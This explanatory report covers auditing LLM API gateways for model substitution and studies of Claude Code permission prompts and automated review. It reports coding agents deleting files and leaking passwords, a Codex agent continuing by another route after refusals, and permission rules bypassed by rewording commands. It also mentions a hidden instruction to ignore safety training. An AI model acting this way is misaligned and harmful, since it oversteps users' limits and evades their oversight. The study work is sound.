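When ChatGPT or Claude switches models, the company that built the models makes the switch and can tell the user. But many developers buy API access from a gateway, a company that resells models from several providers through one interface and one bill. The shop in the refund example might ask a gateway for GPT-5 and get a reply with "GPT-5" in the model name field. The gateway fills in that field, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5 wrote the reply. The gateway might have substituted a cheaper model to save money, or sent the request to the wrong model by mistake.

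The text of a reply doesn't show which model wrote it either. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one model can answer the same question differently each time, and a smaller model could have written almost any reply from a larger one. Asking the model to identify itself helps little. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put identity questions to four open-weight models, 500 times each. The models gave at most their family and developer, and they answered direct questions about their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time.

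Over 100 questions, replies from API services never exactly matched replies from copies of the same models on the researchers' own hardware, even with settings that always pick the most likely next word. This is probably because the services use different hardware and software. A buyer who insisted on an exact match would therefore accuse honest providers.

### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

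A provider can also serve a model badly without meaning to. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens (pieces of text, often words or parts of words). From August 5, this happened to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

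About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even a low misrouting rate can affect many users. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance that at least one goes to the wrong type of server (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30). The actual requests weren't independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky" and follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. As a result, some users got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Misrouting was rarer for customers who bought Claude through cloud companies. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

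The other two faults came from changes Anthropic deployed on August 25 and 26. One was a misconfiguration that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English question might get a reply containing Thai characters. The other was a bug in the compiler that translates Anthropic's code for Google's chips. The bug sometimes discarded the most probable next token, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic reports no case in which a different model answered, so a reply could name the correct model even though its quality had dropped.

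Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers spot-check the model, and releases changes to a small group first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported. Each fault also caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately link the increase to that day's load-balancing change. It fixed the routing on September 4, a month after the first fault began. It has since developed more sensitive tests and plans to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. An outside buyer has to look for such problems without the provider's logs.

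### The audit as a statistical test

Since one reply proves little, an auditor has to compare many. Cai and colleagues describe a model by the probability P(y | x) that it gives reply y to prompt x. The buyer has paid for a model with the distribution P_spec, and the API's replies come from P_actual. The test starts from the hypothesis that the provider is honest:

H₀: P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for all the prompts the buyer might send

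The alternative, H₁, is that the two differ for some of those prompts. Auditors usually set a test's false-positive rate, the probability that it flags an honest provider, at 5%. The test's power is the probability that it flags a real substitution. If the power is also 5%, the test is useless because it flags substitutions no more often than it flags honest providers.

Cai and colleagues tried existing tests mainly on quantized models, whose weights are stored at lower precision to save memory and computing. In earlier work, a trained text classifier had told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one family about 80% of the time. On quantized versions of four models, it was right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Benchmarks were little better at detecting quantization. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% in an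 8-bit version. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher, 33.2% against 29.6%.

Log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token, gave the strongest signal of any software method in the study. But they varied somewhat with hardware and software, and the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. In March 2025, neither Anthropic's API nor Amazon Bedrock returned log-probabilities.

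### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that needs only text from the API, although the auditor must run a trusted copy of the model. In their experiments it worked as follows:

1. Choose 100 prompts from real conversations. Send each one once to the API and 100 times to the trusted copy.
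2. Score every reply. For each token, the trusted copy lists all possible next tokens from most to least probable, and the token's position in that list is its rank. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so a reply made up of the copy's own top choices scores low.
3. For each prompt, find the share of the copy's 100 replies that score below the API's reply, breaking ties at random. This gives a number r between 0 and 1.
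4. Check whether the 100 values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the API runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere among the copy's replies. If it runs another model, the values tend to bunch up.

The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which sorts the n values of r and compares them with evenly spaced points:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

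The auditor rejects H₀ if a value of ω² this large would occur less than 5% of the time with an honest provider.

Zhu and colleagues ran 500 simulated audits for each setting, with replies of at most 30 tokens. They varied the share of requests that went to a substitute from 0 to 100% and averaged the test's statistical power over that range. Against 4-bit versions of three small models, the average was 0.39 for Gemma, 0.59 for Mistral and 0.64 for Llama. Against 8-bit versions it was 0.05, 0.05 and 0.13, so for two of the three the test detected substitution no more often than it raised false alarms. The averages were much higher, between 0.86 and 0.90, when the simulated provider had added a hidden instruction telling the model to ignore its safety training.

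The researchers also tested live services. For Llama-3.2-3B, the test found a difference in 96% of trials at the provider Nebius and 99% at Novita. It flagged Mistral on Hugging Face in 19% of trials and Gemma on Nebius in 31%, both below the 50% the researchers required to call a difference significant. As a control, they ran the same models on a different Nvidia chip, and the test flagged those in 6–9% of trials, close to the expected 5%. An older test that compares replies character by character flagged Mistral on Hugging Face every time, but only because the service left out a space at the start of each reply. When the researchers restored the space, the figure fell to 21%.

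The method requires a trusted copy of the model, so it only works for open-weight models. The shop could use it to check a gateway's Llama, but not its GPT-5. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested it against a provider that knows how it works.

### Why dilution is hard to see

A gateway may divert only some of its requests, which is called dilution. If it diverts a fraction f at random, the buyer receives a mixture of two models. Cai and colleagues' formula for this case, written in terms of f, is:

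P_actual = (1 − f) × P_spec + f × P_alt

Here P_alt is the substitute's distribution. Subtracting P_spec from both sides gives P_actual − P_spec = f × (P_alt − P_spec). At 10% dilution, the auditor therefore has to detect a difference a tenth as large as under full substitution.

Suppose an auditor asks for a random digit, and the genuine model answers 7 in 30% of replies while the substitute answers 7 in 50%. If the substitute handles every request, the auditor has to tell 50% from 30%, which takes about 35 replies for a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If it handles only 10% of requests, the auditor has to tell 32% from 30%, and the same test takes about 3,300 replies. Random error in a measured percentage shrinks only with the square root of the number of replies, so detecting a difference a tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many. At 0.8%, the initial rate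 of Anthropic's routing fault, the test would need about half a million replies.

The formula that Zhu and colleagues prove for the rank-based test gives the same rule. It says that the number of prompts needed is proportional to 1/D when D is small, where D measures how far the ranks are from an even spread:

D = ∫ [F(r) − r]² dr

F(r) is the share of ranks at or below r, which equals r if the provider is honest. Suppose the provider sends a fraction f of requests to a substitute model, and G(r) is the share of ranks at or below r for the substitute alone. Then F(r) = (1 − f)r + f × G(r), so F(r) − r = f × [G(r) − r]. D depends on the square of this difference, so it is f² times its value under full substitution, and the sample needed grows as 1/f². Detecting 10% dilution therefore takes about 100 times as many samples as detecting full substitution. This factor is approximate because the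 proof covers small differences, and full substitution may produce a large one.

In an experiment by Cai and colleagues, an older test had some power to detect full substitution by an 8-bit version of a larger model. When only 20% of the replies came from the 8-bit version, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-positive rate.

### IRIS

There is an important exception to the 1/f² rule. If the substitute sometimes gives replies that the genuine model almost never gives, the auditor can look for those instead of measuring a small shift in an average. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call such a reply a "tell". If a share q of the substitute's replies are tells, the number of queries that guarantees at least one, except with a chance δ of missing, is:

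m = ln(1/δ) / (f × q)

Suppose 20% of the substitute's replies are tells and the auditor accepts a 20% chance of missing the substitution. The formula gives 9 queries for full substitution and 81 for 10% dilution. The number of queries now grows as 1/f, so 10% dilution needs about 10 times as many, rather than 100 times. But keeping false positives below 5% over 81 queries requires that the genuine model produce a tell in no more than about 0.06% of its replies. Confirming that with 95% confidence would take nearly 5,000 genuine replies with no tells, although the auditor can collect them once and reuse them. For two models that are similar enough, Zhang, Zhang and Qin prove that no test can improve on the 1/f² rule.

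The IRIS method asks an API for random numbers or strings. Language models are poor at randomness, and each tends to favour certain digits and patterns. The auditor first collects replies from a trusted source of the genuine model and from possible substitutes, then trains a classifier on 179 features of the text, such as how often each symbol appears. The classifier scores how unlike the genuine model each new reply is. Before contacting the suspect API, the auditor does a small trial run to see how quickly errors fall as replies accumulate, and uses the result to set the number of queries. IRIS averages the scores to test for full substitution, and counts the replies whose scores pass a threshold to test for dilution.

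The same count gives an estimate of the fraction diverted:

f ≈ (share of tells observed − share for the genuine model) / (share for the substitute − share for the genuine model)

If the genuine model produces tells in 2% of replies and the substitute in 50%, then tells in 13 of 80 replies suggest that the gateway sent about 30% of requests to the substitute. Unlike the rank-based test, IRIS doesn't need the model's weights, so the shop could use it to check GPT-5 if it trusts OpenAI's own API as the reference.

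Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested IRIS on 17 models through OpenRouter, a gateway that discloses where it sends requests. They simulated dilution by mixing real replies from two models. With 30% of requests diverted and 80 queries, IRIS detected the dilution 85% of the time on average, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. When they left the substitute model out of the collection of known models, the detection rate fell only to 78%, but IRIS could then give only a minimum for the fraction diverted.

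The 85% average covers 218 of the 272 possible model pairs. The researchers excluded the other 54 because the two models' replies were too hard to tell apart. If IRIS detected almost no substitutions in those pairs, the average over all pairs would be about 68%. Some of the excluded pairs are closely related models, such as two from the GPT-4 family, and a gateway operator trying to save money might well substitute a smaller model from the same family.

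In a separate comparison on six Qwen3 models at 20% dilution, IRIS ranked a diluted batch of 32 replies as more suspicious than an honest batch 99.5% of the time. The rank-based test did so 63% of the time, where 50% would be chance. However, the comparison used IRIS's own prompt for random strings, while Zhu and colleagues designed the rank-based test for everyday conversations.

Even a good audit can leave doubt about a gateway. Suppose 5% of gateways dilute at this level. IRIS flags 85% of those and 1.7% of gateways that don't dilute, a ratio of 50. By the odds formula in the first section, a flag raises the odds of dilution from 1:19 to 50:19, a probability of about 72%. More than a quarter of the flagged gateways would not be diluting, so the shop should repeat the audit before it accuses anyone.

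A correct flag may also not mean that the provider swapped the model. When the researchers compared several OpenRouter providers offering the same open-weight model, IRIS found a difference in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to quantization and low-level software. Few providers would satisfy H₀ if it required exactly the same distribution. A buyer therefore has to decide how large a difference matters, perhaps by also testing the API on their own tasks.

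### What audits of gateways found in 2026

IRIS builds on two studies of commercial services. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) audited ten gateways with 55 questions on mathematics, science, geography and recent events. The study first trained a classifier for each of 24 models on replies from the official APIs, using features such as whether the answer was correct and the number of reasoning steps. The classifiers were highly accurate on new replies from the official APIs, and they did not mistake any of five other models for one of the 24.

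The researchers then sent each question five times to each model on each gateway, which gave 275 replies per model. The table shows the share that the classifiers attributed to the advertised model, for the official APIs and four of the ten gateways. Lin and colleagues masked the gateways' names, so the gateway numbers are only labels.

| Service | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
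| Official API | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Gateway 1 | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| Gateway 2 | 91% | 94% | 58% |
| Gateway 3 | 62% | 48% | 71% |
| Gateway 4 | 47% | 13% | 63% |

Gateway 1 was almost indistinguishable from the official APIs. Gateway 2 looked reliable for GPT-5 but not for Claude, so a buyer who tested one model there would have learned little about the other. A gateway that adds its own instructions or changes the settings could alter the genuine model's replies enough to confuse the classifier, so the 13% for Gateway 4 does not mean that it diverted 87% of GPT-5 requests. Lin and colleagues say only that some gateways may have used a different model, and they describe their results as a snapshot.

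Gateway 3 did worse in other tests. In a 25-turn conversation, the official GPT-4o remembered the user's details in all five trials, while Gateway 3's version passed the second-to-last memory check in only one trial and the last in two. The gateway may have served a weaker model or dropped the start of the conversation without disclosing it. A gateway that serves the right model may still overcharge. One gateway whose replies matched the advertised models 90–96% of the time charged $11.09 for GPT-4o usage that should have cost $6.81 at its own published prices.

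In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, services that resell access to proprietary models where the developers don't offer it, without disclosing where their replies come from. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. They audited 24 model endpoints at three of the services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares replies with those of known models, and three more differed substantially from the official version. Zhang, Zhang and Qin note that one endpoint sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

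Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.8% of the questions in MedQA, a medical benchmark, through Google's API, but about 37% through the shadow services. A paper that used one of these services could report results for a model that never produced them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend that researchers disclose which endpoint they used and verify it where they can. They caution that a fingerprint match makes a substitution more likely but doesn't prove it, and that an endpoint that passes today may change tomorrow. The researchers also selected three popular services, so the failure rate may not hold for the other 14.

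### Signed records and attested hardware

A provider could instead supply evidence with each reply. In the simplest form, the model's developer digitally signs a record of the request, the reply, the model's version and the time. If a gateway passed the signature on, the shop could check that the reply came from OpenAI and that nobody had altered it. This would suit proprietary models, which outsiders cannot run. The signature would not prove that the stated version produced the reply, but it would record the developer's claim, and the shop could hold the developer to it later.

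Attested hardware offers stronger proof. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the server's owner can't read or change. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could run a model inside one. The processor records a hash of the software it starts, which is a short code that changes if any part of the software changes. That software checks the hash of the model's weights before loading them. The processor then signs a report that ties the software to the encrypted connection. A buyer who verifies the report knows which program and weights produced the replies.

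The slowdown from the sealed environment seems manageable. In Cai and colleagues' test with Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 chip, it reduced output by 15% with one request at a time, but by only 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how providers operate. The first token took 9–16% longer to arrive. They did not measure a large model spread over many chips. Cryptographic proofs that a computation ran correctly would not need special hardware, but they still require a great deal of computation for large models.

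Unlike an audit, attestation requires the provider's cooperation. The provider has to buy suitable hardware and publish its serving software for others to check, and the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Anyone can calculate the correct hash of an open-weight model's weights, but with a proprietary model, outsiders can confirm only that the same name always refers to the same weights.

Attestation also doesn't show whether the approved software works properly. If Anthropic had used it in August 2025, a report could have confirmed that the correct weights and approved code were running while the compiler bug was discarding the most probable token. Someone would still have had to compare the model's output with the expected output to find the bug.

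## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes commands and runs them on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission by default before running any command that did more than read information. Anthropic then began making an automated reviewer the default, after an experiment in which people stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

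### What the prompt shows

A developer gives Claude Code a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug. The model then searches the project, edits files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. One session can include hundreds of these steps. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, when the user reviews actions by hand, Claude Code can normally list a folder or search a file without approval, but must ask before it edits a file or runs a command that might change something.

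In the documentation's example, Claude Code asks to run a project's tests. The prompt shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command, `npm test`. The user can approve it once, approve it and stop Claude Code from asking about commands that begin the same way, switch to automated review, or refuse. She can also attach a comment. If she refuses with a comment, the model reads it as the reason and keeps working, but without one, Claude Code normally stops and waits for her.

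When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that covers every later session in the same project, but approval for file edits expires when the session ends. Anthropic offers the option only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow.

AI agents differ in when they ask the user for permission. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, reports that command-line coding agents asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as file edits and commands, while browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared the default settings of six coding agents and found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before changing project files with their built-in tools, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did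 not.

A prompt shows the command but not its effects. Zhong and colleagues point out that `python3 setup.py` looks routine, yet approving it allows any code in that file to run. They also describe an ordinary build command in a project that depends on a malicious package. The package's build script could read the user's private login key, and the prompt would not show this. To judge such a request, the user would have to read the script, which takes much longer than clicking "Yes".

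### How users respond

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks many users click through by reflex, though it acknowledges that most requests are probably safe. Both could produce a high approval rate, so the rate alone doesn't show how carefully users review prompts. Suppose a developer answers 1,000 prompts, 30 of which ask for something dangerous. If she refuses exactly those 30, she approves 97% of the prompts and catches every dangerous request. If she refuses 30 at random, she still approves 97% but catches only about one dangerous request on average.

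Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently don't accept everything they see. But a plan, unlike a command, is written in ordinary language, and rejecting it may only mean that the user wants something changed. Some of the gap between 3% and 39% probably comes from plans needing correction more often than commands do.

The 97% also excludes actions that triggered no prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, which skips permission prompts. In its documentation, Anthropic tells users to choose this mode only in an isolated environment where the agent can't cause damage, but it does not say how many of those sessions ran in one.

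Other users keep the prompts but write rules to avoid many of them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing every command, because such a program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

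### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Some users who stop answering permission prompts supervise the agent by interrupting it while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from the user's message until Claude stops.

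Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A user who approves each step has little reason to interrupt, while one who lets the agent run has to step in when something goes wrong. The explanation is plausible, but the figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it before they became experienced, which would leave a more trusting group.

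*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of logs from real coding sessions, provides a partial check on Anthropic's findings. Its users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5–5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to the agent, which is close to Anthropic's figure for new users. Corrections after a turn had finished were more common. Anthropic reported that Claude paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it, but in *SWE-chat* it asked less often than users interrupted, in only 3.0–3.2% of turns.

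Interrupting is better suited to correcting the direction of a task than to stopping a single dangerous command, because a deletion can finish before the user has read the command. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they stepped in. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% named a risky or destructive command. An experienced user may therefore be good at noticing that Claude is fixing the wrong bug but still not interrupt in time to stop it from deleting a folder.

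### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Measuring how well people catch dangerous commands requires knowing which commands are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the experiment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their answers to permission prompts.

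Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, which gave one response per tester. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

The experiment compared these answers with the decisions of Claude Code's automated reviewer on the same commands. The reviewer is a model that, in auto mode, checks Claude's actions in place of the user and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually tries a safer approach or asks the user.

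The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one stopped a command that the other allowed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

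Testers who had seen few prompts before the dangerous one blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more. The automated reviewer's catch rate did not change with session length. The decline among testers fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even when they had answered few prompts.

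### How much an approval tells us

The odds formula from the first section shows how much an approval should raise the odds that a command is safe. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so even if they approved every safe command, their approval would raise the odds by a factor of only 1/0.864 ≈ 1.16. The automated reviewer allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, so its approval raises the odds by a factor of at most 9.1. After 50 prompts, a person's approval raises the odds by a factor of at most about 1.05, so it is very weak evidence that the command is safe.

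These are upper limits because Anthropic gives no error rates for safe commands in the experiment. If testers refused 3% of safe commands, the overall refusal rate in ordinary use, their factor would fall slightly to 1.12. A reviewer that blocked 5% of safe commands would still have a factor of about 8.6. As in the refund example, false alarms make little difference to the value of an approval, but they matter a great deal to someone trying to finish a job, who could run nothing if a reviewer caught every dangerous command by blocking all commands.

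Suppose an agent asks for approval to run 100,000 commands, 100 of which are dangerous. People who caught dangerous commands at the same rate as the testers would approve 86 of the 100, and the automated reviewer would approve 11. If both had to approve each command, about 10 dangerous ones would get through.

Together, the testers and the reviewer stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. If the testers' and reviewer's mistakes had been independent, the testers should have caught about 16. The commands that the reviewer missed were probably harder for people to recognise too. In the example, adding a person to the automated review would mean answering 100,000 prompts to stop, on average, fewer than one extra dangerous command.

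### Problems with the evidence

With 1,053 testers, the 13.6% figure is unlikely to be off by more than about two percentage points due to chance alone. The larger uncertainty is whether developers behave the same way in their own work.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and people may reasonably approve a command in a temporary environment that they would refuse on a personal laptop. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software practitioners, supports this. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Knowing they were being evaluated could have made the testers more careful, unless they thought that only their coding counted.

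The experiment may therefore underestimate how many dangerous commands developers catch, but only a very large error would reverse the comparison. Even if they caught three times as many on their own projects, they would stop only 41%, less than half the reviewer's rate.

The result also depends on the commands used. Anthropic calls them clearly dangerous but doesn't list them or say how many different ones the testers saw. A command can also be dangerous for reasons that its text doesn't reveal. For example, deleting a folder called `old_data` is sensible if someone has copied it but disastrous otherwise. A developer might know whether a copy exists, but a hired tester could not, and the automated reviewer might not either. The 89% applies to these planted commands and may be too high for subtler mistakes.

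The fall from 17% to 5% also needs careful interpretation, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people. The comparison is fair if the vendor chose at random when the command appeared. If fast workers tended to collect more prompts before the planted one, some of the decline may reflect their haste rather than fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers had passed 50 prompts, and in a group of 100, a 5% catch rate would mean that only five people caught the command.

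Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells models for long unattended tasks and frequent prompts slow those tasks down. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes that a developer submits for others to accept). Using an outside vendor and not telling the testers the purpose reduce the risk of bias, but an independent repetition with the commands published would be more convincing.

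A company could test whether its own reviewers notice bad proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting harmless but materially incorrect proposals and blocking them before they take effect. It also recommends recording how long people take to approve and how often they edit or reject. A small company would get only a rough estimate. If 50 developers each received one planted prompt and seven caught it, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 26%. A manager could still conclude from that result that the approvals were not protecting much.

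### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's second comparison used real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged for review. All came from users who had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

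These sessions involved real projects, which removes one objection to the experiment. But users chose their own permission modes. A developer working on a bank's payment system may keep manual approval because a mistake would be serious. Her sessions could contain more severe harm even if manual review were the better check.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 63 involved serious unrequested harm. If Anthropic's systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged. The grading model could also make errors, such as misjudging what a user had meant to allow.

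The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested and agrees with the experiment's result, but it is not strong enough evidence to show that auto mode prevented more than half of the harm. The experiment is better evidence because every tester and the automated reviewer faced a command known to be dangerous.

### What developers say about their approvals

Independent studies suggest some reasons for the low catch rate. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the survey respondents, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them, and 21% that they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. A third of survey respondents said they had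 become less careful over time.

About 77% of the developers said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. These reports are hard to accept at face value, because most of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command. People may sincerely intend to examine deletions but fail to notice one among dozens of harmless requests.

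Salerno and colleagues also found that deadlines reduced scrutiny. They conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure and shouldn't count as evidence of what a user wants. This is a problem for software that learns permissions from past clicks. A developer who approves 40 file edits because she is late has not necessarily decided that the agent may edit those files at any time.

Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't necessarily review the agents' actions carefully before approving them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 105 people said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that their agents wrote, but 61% of them often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 67% for the other respondents, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two kinds of review cover different risks. Reviewing the finished code can find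 a bug, but it won't reveal that the agent read a password file while working.

Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how much they heard about incidents and how many requests they approved. The survey can't show what caused the difference, but it suggests that warning developers about accidents is unlikely to be enough to make them review actions more carefully.

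Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. A diff gives the reviewer something specific to check, though careful people may also be more likely to read diffs.

Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither used a representative sample. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and other unreliable responses. The percentages from both surveys are better for showing that a habit is common than for estimating how common it is.

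### When prompts fail in practice

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. The reports cover deleted home directories, overwritten work and leaked passwords, as well as security flaws that had not yet harmed anyone. About a third concerned Claude Code.

Problems with user review were a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for permission, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information for a sound decision. Six reports involved both problems. The researchers think the two are connected, because people who see many uninformative prompts have a reason to turn them off.

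These counts don't measure how often prompts fail, because people rarely file a public report when a prompt prevents an accident, and nobody knows how many sessions produced the 290 reports. An AI agent did much of the initial classification, which the researchers then checked. But the reports show a kind of failure that the tester experiment largely left out, since the testers saw commands whose danger was visible in the text. In the 31 cases with uninformative prompts, even a careful reader might have approved.

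Failures in the software around the model, such as filters that an agent could get past with a different command, contributed to 218 reports, more than user review did. The model's mistakes contributed to 168. Claude Code's permission rules have a similar limitation because they match the text of a command. A rule that blocks commands beginning with `git push` does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing.

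Answering "No" to one command also does not necessarily rule out another way to reach the same result. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and he could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits he had tried to set.

### Automated review by default

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Users who had set a different default kept it. Business customers on the Enterprise plan, and developers using Claude through the API or cloud companies, still had to turn auto mode on themselves, though Anthropic planned to change this. On October 22, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans.

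Developers who had been starting in bypass mode had no check, and they gain an automated reviewer if they accept the new default. Those who actually read every prompt lose their own check, though they can switch back. Judging by the figures, the first group is probably much larger.

Anthropic does not claim that auto mode removes the risk, and the reviewer in its experiment allowed 116 dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business and its customers depend on. The experiment gives little reason to think that an ordinary permission prompt would help much with such changes. A person is more likely to be useful if she sees only a few requests and has information that the software lacks, such as whether another team still uses the database that Claude is trying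 to delete.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes "ask" rules, which bring up a prompt for particular commands even in auto mode. A developer could use these rules to reserve her own approval for commands that change the live database and let the automated reviewer handle routine work. She would have to list the commands in advance, and a differently worded command might not match her rule. She would also need to check what a command would change before answering the prompt.

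## Experiments with fewer and clearer approval requests

To approve only the most important actions, a developer has to decide which ones the agent should ask about, and each request has to show her enough information to judge the action. Three papers from 2026 study parts of this problem. Turan calculates how often an agent should ask, Yan tests whether people can decide their answers in advance, and Hossain and colleagues test what a request should show.

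### A model of a reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, asks whether an agent that requests more approvals is always safer. In the model, a program gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. It lets the action run if the score is below a threshold θ and otherwise asks a person. The person's reliability r is the probability of catching a dangerous action, and it depends on ℓ, the number of requests so far:

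r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C requests, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Each further request lowers reliability by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 50% of dangerous actions at request 50 and 20% from request 65 onwards.

A dangerous action gets through if the program lets it run or the reviewer approves it. If there are D dangerous actions, the expected share that gets through is:

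[number scored below θ + Σ (1 − r(ℓ))] / D

The sum covers the dangerous actions that reach the reviewer. A higher threshold lets more dangerous actions run without review, but leaves the reviewer less tired when checking the rest.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. Simple rules scored the clear cases, and Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, scored the others. Turan labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous.

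| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
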